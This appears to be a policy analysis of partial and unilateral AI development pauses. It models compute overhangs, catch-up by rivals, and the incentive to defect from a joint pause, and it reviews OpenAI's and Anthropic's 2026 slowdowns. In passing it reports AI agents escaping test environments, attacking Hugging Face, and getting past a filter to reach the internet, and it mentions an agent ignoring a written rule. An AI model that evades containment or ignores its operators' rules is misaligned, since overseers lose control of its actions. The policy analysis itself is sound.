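The largest difference is that the scientists could use their pause to adopt dependable safeguards. They already knew how to build sealed laboratories, and they could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. AI developers have nothing as dependable, as their agents' escapes from test environments in July 2026 showed. The biologists also went back to roughly the experiments they had worried about, so years without an accident gave them good reason to relax. An AI developer that resumes work builds a stronger model than any it has tested, so a safe year with the old one is much less reassuring.

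## Whether a partial pause only delays capabilities

Critics of a partial pause often say that it would only delay dangerous AI. This complaint combines the question of how much later dangerous systems would arrive with the question of whether they would be safer when they did. The AI Futures Project defines pacing by dates alone, as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability get developed in a country or worldwide. But it wants to control the dates in order to reduce existential risk, which a later date does not guarantee.

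### The date and the risk

A pause delays the arrival of dangerous AI by its full length if everything that drives progress stops, including the growth of compute, and later resumes as before. The delay is shorter if some of that activity continues, such as buying chips or testing new methods on small models. There may be no delay at all if the paused activity was not the bottleneck, an objection critics raised to the 2023 letter. A halt to releases can also leave the date unchanged, because laboratories can keep training models.

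The risk of catastrophe can fall even if capabilities arrive no later. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory could raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute by taking all of the increase from the compute that serves customers. Capability research would continue at full speed and the takeoff period would still last 18 months, but Gan's formulas give a probability of catastrophe of about 46 percent instead of 75. By contrast, a full year's delay in which researchers learn nothing slightly raises the probability. These figures rest on illustrative judgements, not measurements.

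### How an overhang builds up

The most common reason for expecting a pause to achieve little is the overhang, which builds up in three steps.

1. *Chips accumulate.* Developers order chips and data centres years ahead, and these keep arriving during a pause. The chips need not sit idle. A developer can use them to serve customers and move them to training on the day the pause ends.
2. *Methods improve.* Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, partly through small experiments that most proposals allow.
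3. *The next training run jumps.* Developers put the extra chips and the better methods into one run, and skip the models they would otherwise have built in between.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set out this argument in his account of the 2023 debate. A pause might slow improvements in methods very slightly, because researchers would have fewer large models to test their ideas on, but it would not slow improvements in chips at all. Gradual progress seems safer than a jump because developers can find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they build more powerful ones.

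The size of the jump depends on how fast methods improve and compute grows. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Methods may improve faster now that AI does part of the research. If methods kept improving at the eight-month rate and developers doubled their compute every six months, the first run after a six-month pause would be equivalent to one with 3.4 times the compute of the last run before it.

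Most of that doubling, though, has come from higher spending rather than better chips. If budgets stayed flat and chips gave twice as much compute per dollar every two years, the figure would be about 2.0. An overhang therefore results largely from developers continuing to invest during the pause.

Even after the larger jump, the new model would be no stronger than the one developers would have had by the same date without a pause. Without the pause, they would have reached that level in several smaller steps, which the overhang lets them skip. How much the missing steps matter depends on what developers would have learned from each intermediate model and whether they would have acted on it.

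Developers also might not catch up completely, because a laboratory that stopped training large models would have missed lessons that researchers cannot learn from small ones. In Gan's equations, a laboratory that pauses for a year must still do all the research it skipped, though with more compute. In the 2023 argument, progress depends mainly on accumulated resources, which makes it easier to expect a pause to delay nothing.

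Politics could make the jump larger. In the same debate, Nora Belrose predicted that governments would face pressure to end a pause quickly as countries outside it caught up, making it hard to lift the restrictions gradually. She also expected laboratories to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by building models with fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than GPT-4 but using them more efficiently. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has a similar worry about the policy it favours, because compute left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

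### How much of a year's halt survives

The delays below are calculated from Gan's equations, but Gan does not report them. They are the delays that remain if a laboratory halts capability research for 12 months and then returns to its usual share of compute.

Compute quadruples every year in the scenario, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The laboratory's *research capacity* therefore doubles every year. If capacity is 1 at month 0, it is 2^(t/12) at month t, and the total research the laboratory can do by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Better models also speed up research, but the speedup at each level of capability is the same with or without a pause, so it does not affect the comparison.

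For a halt at the start of the takeoff period, the calculation has four steps.

1. Without a pause, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, so it requires 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research.
2. The laboratory does no capability research until month 12, but its compute keeps growing, so it restarts with a capacity of 2.
3. Between month 12 and month t, it does 2^(t/12) − 2 units of research. This reaches 1.83 when 2^(t/12) = 3.83, which happens at month 23.2.
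4. The takeoff period ends at month 23.2 instead of month 18, so the delay is 5.2 months.

If the halt starts at month 12, the laboratory has already done 1 unit of research and has 0.83 units left. It restarts at month 24 with a capacity of 4 and finishes when 2^(t/12) = 4.83, at month 27.3. The delay is 9.3 months. The table adds two other start dates.

| Halt | Time the remaining work would have taken | Time it takes after the restart | Delay at the end |
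|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–12 | 18 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Months 6–18 | 12 months | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Months 12–24 | 6 months | 3.3 months | 9.3 months |
| Months 15–27 | 3 months | 1.6 months | 10.6 months |

A later halt delays AI longer because the laboratory has less work left in which to make up the lost time. But if the laboratory keeps safety research at its usual share during the pause and then resumes its old path, a halt at month 15 leaves a 67 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 40 percent for a halt at month 0. A government that judged pauses only by how long they delayed AI would therefore choose the later halt, despite its higher risk.

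The delay also shrinks as capabilities advance. After a halt at month 0, the first model stronger than the current one arrives almost a year late, the model halfway up the capability scale about 6 months late and the final one 5.2 months late. A rival could overtake the laboratory early on, when the delay is longest, so Gan counts the pause as using up a full year of the laboratory's lead even though it delays the final model by less than half a year.

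The laboratory makes up time by moving faster, including through the most dangerous stretch. It covers the upper half of the capability scale in about 2.1 months instead of 2.9. If testers need a month to evaluate a model, they can finish only two evaluations in that time. If fast progress is itself dangerous, a possibility Gan's equations leave out, the faster pace is another disadvantage of the pause.

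### If investment stops as well

Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the laboratory does. If investors stopped paying for new chips during the halt and then resumed at the old rate, the laboratory would restart with the compute it had when it stopped. A 12-month halt would then delay the end by the full 12 months, no matter when the halt started.

If compute grew half as fast as usual during a halt at month 0, doubling once in the year, the delay would be 8.4 months. If compute stood still for the year and took another six months to start growing again because suppliers had cancelled plans for data centres, the delay would be about 15.7 months, longer than the halt itself.

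A short pause would probably have little effect on investment. Anthropic has to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing however its business does, so most of the chips it has ordered would still arrive. A known end date would also give developers a reason to keep buying, since whoever had the most chips when the pause ended would move fastest. Investors would be more likely to hold back if they did not know when the pause would end, or if they expected a limit on training afterwards.

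### Following the old schedule with an eighth of the compute

The growth in compute that produces an overhang can also be used for safety research. After a year's pause, a laboratory could use its extra chips to catch up, or it could follow its original development schedule a year late and have chips left over for this research. The second option is the *replay* in Gan's learn-then-replay policy.

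Suppose the laboratory has 100 units of compute at month 0. At full speed it would give 50 of them to capability research. If it waits a year, it has 400 units, but the first month of the original schedule still takes 50, or one eighth of the total. The fraction stays at one eighth because the compute the schedule requires grows at the same rate as the laboratory's total. Every level of capability arrives exactly 12 months late, and capability research takes one eighth of the laboratory's compute instead of half, which leaves three eighths for other uses.

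The table applies Gan's formulas to a 12-month halt at month 0. In one version the laboratory spends the year entirely on safety research, and in the other it uses all its compute to serve customers. The second column lists the shares for capability research, safety research and customers, in that order.

| What the laboratory does after the restart | Shares of compute | Delay at the end | Catastrophe if the year went to safety | Catastrophe if the year went to customers |
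|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resumes at its usual shares | 50 / 5 / 45% | 5.2 months | 12% | 70% |
| Replays the old schedule, surplus to customers | 12.5 / 5 / 82.5% | 12 months | 9% | 57% |
| Replays the old schedule, surplus to safety | 12.5 / 42.5 / 45% | 12 months | 3% | 23% |
| Replays the old schedule, everything else to safety | 12.5 / 87.5 / 0% | 12 months | 2% | 13% |

The top right figure comes closest to the critics' complaint. The laboratory stops for a year, sells services, and then makes up more than half of the lost time. The arrival date is about five months later, and the risk falls by about five percentage points.

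If the laboratory instead keeps to its old schedule after the same halt and moves the surplus into safety, the probability of catastrophe falls to 23 percent, even though researchers had no compute of their own for safety work during the pause. Most of the benefit in that case therefore comes after the pause. If the laboratory spends the year on safety, most of the benefit comes from the pause itself, but the remaining risk is still either 12 percent or 3 percent, depending on how the laboratory restarts.

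Customers can keep their usual share when the surplus moves into safety, but they wait a year longer for each improvement and get nothing during a year devoted wholly to safety. Gan estimates that, after such a year, customers lose 4.7 percent of the value of five years' services if the replay gives them the surplus, and 13 percent if it gives everything beyond their usual share to safety.

These results depend on safety research being about as productive as the scenario assumes, and on its findings holding for stronger models. Gan's model also ties what researchers learn to safety's share of compute rather than its number of chips. In the third row, safety researchers have 34 times as many chips at the restart as at month 0, but learn only about twice as fast. This may be too pessimistic if they can use the extra chips well, or too optimistic if they run short of ideas or trained people.

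A replay is also hard to enforce. The laboratory has to keep three eighths of its compute out of capability research for 18 months, even though using it there would bring the next model sooner. Gan points out that if a rule limited capability research to a fixed share of compute, a laboratory might buy more chips to restore its speed. Limiting the amount of research compute would prevent this, but inspectors would still have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is harder than distinguishing training from serving customers.

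### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The laboratories' own pauses in 2026 were all partial, and much shorter than Gan's example. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models improve by trial and error. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that for two weeks it stopped the part that prepares models for deployment, and that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It moved resources into safety in the meantime. Customers could still use existing models, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after lifting the hold. The pause probably delayed that release only a little, if at all.

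The evidence on whether the two weeks made OpenAI's systems safer is not encouraging. On 20 September, just over three weeks after the restart, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI had improved some of its controls by then, and the agent did far less harm than the ones in July, but two weeks had not been enough to make containment reliable.

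OpenAI stopped that run and then went further than it had in August. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. That wording would still allow work on weaker models. OpenAI said it would restart when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it didn't set a date. This condition suits the problem better than a two-week limit because nobody knew how long the repairs would take, but it left OpenAI to decide when the condition was met.

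Outsiders have little evidence beyond OpenAI's statements of what stopped and when. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but its investigation does not confirm that a training run was later paused. Anthropic also slowed some of its work over the summer. In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step, but that he wanted slowdowns that people could predict and verify at every frontier company. He thought that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

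### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, and the delay was not a reaction to an accident, according to Amodei. Tech Trenches reports that the company also held back some newer models from general release until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

Much of Anthropic's other work continued, including smaller-scale research. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei admits in a note to his essay that this research will recover some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Both UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* report the admission. Researchers often find better methods in smaller experiments, so in January Anthropic may start a more efficient run than the one it had planned for November.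 It will probably have more chips as well.

Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how much of such a delay might remain by the end of the takeoff period. Suppose a laboratory stopped all capability research for six weeks and then returned to its usual share of compute. Takeoff would end about 15 days late if the pause began at month 0, and about 30 days late if it began at month 12. Anthropic did not stop all its research, which suggests an even shorter delay. But nobody knows where Anthropic is on Gan's scale, or whether its compute grows as fast as the scenario assumes.

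The equations also leave out staffing, where Anthropic may have given up the most. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are to follow, including leaders of its capability work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If they stay in their new jobs, capability research could be slower, and safety research faster, long after pretraining starts. This resembles a replay with the surplus going to safety, except that the surplus is researchers instead of chips. Diario TI also reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the staff could move back.

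Anthropic used some of the time to make its models harder to steal. It trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, is replacing outside software with its own, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This lowers the risk that someone with fewer scruples gets hold of a dangerous model. It does less to prevent the danger in Gan's scenario, a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Stronger internal security might help contain such a model, but only better alignment would change its goals.

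Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this general approach is enough. He accepts that careful safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but criticises Amodei for asserting, without much argument, that careful work and moderate caution will also keep the risk from much stronger AI acceptably low. If Mowshowitz is right, six weeks of careful work could make the next model safer but do little about the much stronger models that matter most.

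### The 14-day rule

Anthropic's other measure is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. Researchers can still use the previous model, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage. In Gan's scenario, using a model two weeks out of date would slow research by about 2 percent at month 6 and about 16 percent at month 17, neither of which is a large delay.

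Because safety work is exempt, researchers can study the new model for two weeks before it helps to build the next one. That could lower the risk even if the arrival date hardly moved. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capability work. Its writer, who programs with AI agents and has seen one ignore a rule in capital letters twice, thinks a written promise of this kind is easy to break and that rules hold only when software enforces them. Automatically blocking capability projects from using the new model would answer part of his objection, but someone would still have to label projects as safety or capability work.

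### Telling a real delay from a gap in the schedule

Laboratories do not pretrain new models continuously, so a company could describe an ordinary gap between runs as a pause. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the six weeks on the later stages of their training. In that case the pause would require no sacrifice from Anthropic and would not delay its next model.

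Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October is some evidence against this, and it persuaded even Tech Trenches that the company had delayed something. In it, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors, gave protection against theft as the reason, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The prospectus is better evidence than a blog post by the chief executive, but it does not show how much research continued.

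Investors did not treat the delay as expensive. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the news came out, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The blog also compares the delay with an earlier one that attracted less attention, when Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a several-month lead. The earlier delay was longer, but it held up a release and not necessarily the training of the next model.

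Others on LessWrong thought a sham pause was unlikely. One argued that Anthropic was making a real sacrifice by moving so many researchers out of capability work, and another that an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. A commenter called Afterimage expected Anthropic to keep its word because cheating now would destroy trust for very little gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. That exception is serious because most proposals for a late pause depend on companies keeping their word in those months.

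Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei called such evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The evaluators could find out when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining and what it used its chips for in November and December. In January, they could also check whether the new run was larger than the one it replaced and whether the researchers who had moved to safety were still there. But outsiders would learn this only if the evaluators were free to publish their findings.

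## What happens when the leader pauses alone

A developer or country that pauses alone can stay ahead only for a limited time, because its rivals keep working, as Anthropic's did while it delayed its next model. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan explains why some leaders with a six-month lead could pause for much longer than six months.

### Why a follower slows down as it catches up

A follower makes progress partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. It can read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff, train on the leader's model outputs, or steal the leader's methods. Gan calls this *diffusion* and assumes a follower learns more this way the further behind it is. Once the leader stops, it produces nothing new to copy, and the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

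In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining capability gap G each month. The follower's total speed is a + δG. If G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, the catch-up time follows in three steps.

1. *The lead.* If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag in months is the gap divided by its speed, or G₀/(a + δG₀).
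2. *The gap after the halt.* The gap now shrinks at the follower's speed, quickly at first and then more slowly. After t months it is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
3. *The catch-up time.* The follower draws level when this expression reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Let u stand for δG₀/a, the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time is then T* = ln(1 + u)/δ.

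The ratio of the catch-up time to the lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. For a follower that copies almost nothing, this ratio is close to 1, so the leader can stop for about as long as its lead before the follower catches up. The ratio increases as the follower depends more on copying.

Gan takes a 6-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is therefore 2, which requires u to be about 3.92. Copying must then supply 3.92/4.92, or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress when the leader stops.

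We can check this by measuring progress in units of what the follower achieves in its last month before the halt. The gap is 6 units. The follower's own research supplies 0.20 units a month and copying supplies 0.80, so δ is 0.80/6, or 0.133. The catch-up time is ln(4.92)/0.133, which is 12 months. The table shows how the follower slows down as it catches up.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed | Share of progress from copying |
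|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. A leader that estimated its remaining time from how fast the follower was catching up after a month or two would restart too early.

Nobody has measured how much any real follower depends on copying. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at 4 to 8 months, which implies a copying share of 94 to 58 percent if the catch-up time is 12 months. Gan's full model, in which compute grows and better models speed up research, gives 81 percent.

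A follower that relies on its own research is much more dangerous to a leader that stops than one that copies the leader. In the full model, a follower that is six months behind but keeps pace without copying anything catches up in 6.0 months. If it also has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage.

A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. In the simple version, the follower never overtakes as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the example is only a fifth of the leader's old pace. But the gap still narrows, which reduces how long the leader could later stop completely before the follower caught up. If the leader halves its speed, the gap shrinks towards 2.2 units and that time falls from 12 months to 6.8.

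### What a year's pause achieves

Gan uses the full model to estimate the global probability of catastrophe when the follower races whatever the leader does. The follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's usual rate. For the main results, Gan assumes that the danger from both countries' AI ends as soon as either country's AI reaches the top of the capability scale, for instance because the winner uses its AI to defend against the other's. In the last column, the danger from each country's AI instead continues until that AI reaches the top. All the figures rest on illustrative judgements.

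| Leader's policy | Global probability of catastrophe | Part from the leader's AI | Part from the follower's AI | Global probability if the first arrival does not end the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67 points | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19 points | 10 points | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53 points | 18 points | 96% |
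| No pause, but 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11 points | 31 points | 86% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49 points | 47 points | 99% |
| Older models for AI research | 87% | 51 points | 36 points | 97% |

If the leader pauses alone and uses the pause for safety research, the probability falls from 80 to 29 percent. The same pause left it at 15 percent in the single-laboratory version of the scenario. The probability is higher here because the follower adds its own danger and the leader uses its accumulated compute to advance faster after the pause.

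If the leader pauses for more than 12 months, the follower overtakes it. A leader that pauses for the full 12 months restarts just as the follower catches up, so it will have fallen behind if it overestimated its lead.

In this scenario, the leader can be overtaken and still win the race to superintelligence. If it paused for 36 months while the follower advanced, it would still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. By Gan's equations, the follower would need until about month 48, because it would have nobody left to copy, and its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. The 12-month limit therefore matters mainly if even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower could use it for cyberattacks. Governments may well think that it is.

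Better security would allow a longer pause. If the leader could halve diffusion, it could pause for 15.2 months instead of 12.0, which would leave an 18 percent probability of catastrophe. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through export controls on chips, would allow a pause of 13.5 months and leave a 24 percent probability. Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either measure. Still, Anthropic's work on protecting its models from theft may help more with a future pause than with the safety of its next model.

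### The best date for a pause by one country

In the main scenario, the best time for the leader to pause is month 0, as in the single-laboratory version with a constant safety yield. Gan also tries a takeoff period of 36 months. The best time is then month 14.8, the longest possible pause is 11.9 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent, from 87 percent in a race.

The growth of compute is probably part of the reason for the later date. By the method of the last section, an 11.9-month pause at month 0 would delay the end of a 36-month takeoff period by only about 2 months, because the leader would have so long to catch up. Starting the pause at month 14.8 would delay the end by about 4.4 months, giving researchers more time in total.

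A leader that doesn't know how long the takeoff period will last cannot know whether to pause at once or wait more than a year. Waiting until month 14.8 would be a serious mistake if the takeoff period lasted 18 months, because most of the benefit of a pause would be gone by then.

### How rules at home can raise the risk abroad

The worst results in the table come from the ceiling on monthly risk and the requirement to use older models for AI research. Without a rival, the leader would lower its probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent with the ceiling, or to 68 percent with the older-model rule. When the follower races, the global probability rises to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the older-model rule.

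Both rules slow the leader mostly in the late stages, when models are already powerful. The follower keeps copying and nearly catches up, so two very capable systems are in use at once for many months, and the follower's has had much less safety research. The leader also takes longer to reach the top level of capability and end the danger. If the leader instead gives 5 percent of its compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout, it spreads the delay over the whole period. The follower's AI still accounts for most of the danger, but the global probability falls to 41 percent.

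The damage from the two rules depends on the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger for everyone. If it doesn't, neither rule does worse than a full-speed race, which already carries a 99 percent probability of catastrophe. But the pause then achieves little, since it lowers the probability by 5 points instead of 51.

The case for a unilateral pause in Gan's model is weakest where it requires the leader to have an AI that is under control and able to stop another country's dangerous systems. The leader's government would also have to be willing to use it that way. Gan describes this as an assumption, not a result.

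A leader that pauses alone can lower the risk by helping its rival with safety. Suppose the danger continues after the first arrival. If the follower learned as much from its own safety work as the leader does at its usual rate, the same pause would leave a 62 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 94 percent. If the follower instead added half of the leader's safety findings to its own, the probability would be 47 percent. A country that pauses alone therefore has good reason to publish its safety research while guarding its capability research. Some findings belong to both, however, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful.

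### How large real leads are

Amodei wrote in his November essay, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Gan's six-month lead is at the lower end of that 6-to-12-month range.

The smaller of these leads is probably also the less durable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have enormous compute and don't need to copy one another. A three-month lead lasts only about 2.6 months once the leader stops, under Gan's formula for a follower that matches the leader's compute and copies nothing. A complete six-week halt would use up more than half of that. Anthropic's delay was not a complete halt, so Anthropic presumably lost less of its lead.

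The leads over China may last longer if Chinese laboratories have less compute and depend more on copying, but there are signs that these leads are short. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model published on 4 November 2026, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index of model performance, a smaller gap than Amodei's figures would suggest.

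Comparisons of published models can make the gap between leaders and followers look smaller or larger than it is. A laboratory can tune a model to do well on known tests, which makes followers look closer than they are. Leaders also keep their best models to themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both had unreleased models far more capable than anything they had shipped. To judge how long its industry could pause, a government would need to know about those models and any that Chinese laboratories had not published.

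Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, the weeks when Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining. The first signs of Google's return to the front came in October, when Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* that Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index and seemed far better than the model Google had announced two weeks earlier. Outsiders could not yet use Carbon. Google says the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI also released new versions of its Astra and Sol models in November.

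These releases show how quickly the ranking of the leading companies can change, but not how the delay affected Anthropic's position, because Google and OpenAI must have started work on those models well before November. A delay to pretraining affects the leader's position only from the date the delayed model would have come out, so any loss from this one will not be visible until 2027.

### The lead Anthropic spent on Mythos

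Holding back Mythos was probably Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint so far. In a reply on X on 21 October 2026, Amodei included it among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's political conduct. Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Amodei wrote.

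Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic used the four months to give a small group of partners access to it, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. According to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* (2026), the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the partners included Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. Mint considered the approach sensible, partly because rivals would eventually develop the same abilities.

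They did so within months. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was at most eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, which fits Amodei's estimate of the gap with China. The defenders therefore had a real but short head start. It was also less secure than it should have been, because an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches.

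It is unclear how much of a lead Anthropic had to sacrifice. After it announced Mythos in April, the writer Ramez Naam calculated that the model had taken Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thinks the comparison means something but reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted it. If Naam is right, Anthropic had less to give up than "several months" suggests. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic did give up a lot through the nine decisions, but that other considerations forced several of them.

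A company that holds back a release mainly loses sales, since its research can continue. Rivals also find it harder to copy a model they cannot use. In Gan's terms, Anthropic may have reduced diffusion during those months and so kept more of its capability lead than its commercial lead. A halt to training has the opposite effect, because the follower can still copy everything the leader has released.

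Anthropic had made a similar choice in 2022. NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* reports that the company had an early version of its first model before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. That restraint ended once OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Anthropic followed in March 2023. Amodei thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Nobody had agreed on how to use the extra months.

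### What happens when the lead runs out

Supporters of an immediate international halt think the basic flaw of a unilateral pause is that it lasts a few months, or a few years at best, before the race resumes. Nobody can count on researchers solving the problem in that time, because nobody knows exactly what they need to solve. Getting AI to pursue its developers' goals might not be enough, for example, if those goals were bad or competition pushed people to hand over too much control.

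A leader pausing alone cannot wait for a solution, so the objection is correct on that point. In Gan's scenario the leader doesn't have to, because each month of research makes later models somewhat safer and a year removes most of the danger the leader itself poses. The objection therefore depends on whether safety improves gradually or only after a breakthrough. If researchers need a breakthrough that takes ten years, using up a 12-month lead on a pause gains almost nothing, and another developer may move ahead.

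Whoever catches up while the leader pauses may be less careful. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI accepts that this would be a fair worry about a pause of fixed length. People worried about the dangers of AI founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and a pause might give companies without that background time to catch up. PauseAI answers that it wants a pause to last until developers can prove that AI is safe, so that nobody could build unsafe systems when it ended.

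This answer works only if the pause also binds the companies that are catching up. PauseAI largely agrees and does not defend stopping alone. It compares a national pause to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, and it wants a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. It also says that a national pause could be worse than no pause if it lets a worse actor reach AGI first.

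### Saving the lead

Supporters of a surgical pause want the leading company to save its lead for when it matters most, because a company that uses up its lead by pausing over a fairly harmless model has none left when it faces a dangerous one. Pausing early may also reduce the company's influence over its rivals. Amodei defends Anthropic's "race to the top", its attempt to raise the industry's standards by example, but says it works only for a company at the frontier.

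In Gan's scenario, if both countries race at full speed, the leader could pause for 12 months at the start and for at least 9.9 months at any later point, so waiting would shorten the possible pause by about two months at most. Real leads look much less dependable. Google's autumn releases suggest that a rival can erase a lead in weeks, whether or not the leader has paused, so a leader that waits for the decisive moment may no longer have a lead when it comes.

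A leader may also be able to regain its lead. In the simple version of the model, suppose the leader stops until the follower catches up and then resumes its old speed. The follower can copy very little at first, so it falls behind again. The gap, originally 6 units, recovers to 3.3 after six months and 4.8 after a year. A leader that paused early would then have most of its lead available for a second pause.

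But this works only against a follower that depends on copying. A rival with its own large research programme and as much compute as the leader would not fall behind again when the leader restarted. The case for saving a lead is therefore strongest among American companies, whose leads are short and hard to win back. It is weaker for the United States as a whole, if Chinese laboratories do rely heavily on American work.

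## When holding back is in each rival's interest

A leader that pauses alone loses ground to its rival. If both paused, neither would lose ground and both would be safer, but critics say each would still do better by carrying on, whatever the other did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat this as the main objection to a ban on superintelligence. They cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which gave Alibaba as an example. The Chinese company's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Whether the critics are right depends on how each side values the four possible outcomes.

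### The incentive to defect

Gan puts numbers on these outcomes for two countries that have agreed to pause. A country values its survival at 1 and sole control over the strongest AI at another 4. If both countries make the same choice, each expects half of that control. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The probability of a catastrophe, which destroys everything of value, is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. All these numbers are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

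| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

When both countries pause, each has a 90 percent chance of surviving with half of the control, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If one country secretly advances while its rival keeps the agreement, its expected payoff is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

A country does better by advancing than by pausing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6). This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer a joint pause. Even a country that would gladly keep the agreement has a reason to break it if it expects its rival to do so.

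Each country is 1.5 worse off in a race than under a joint pause. The higher risk of catastrophe accounts for 0.9 of this and spending on development for the other 0.6. Each country would therefore give up at most 1.5 to make an agreement work, for instance by inspecting the other's data centres.

### When the dilemma becomes a problem of trust

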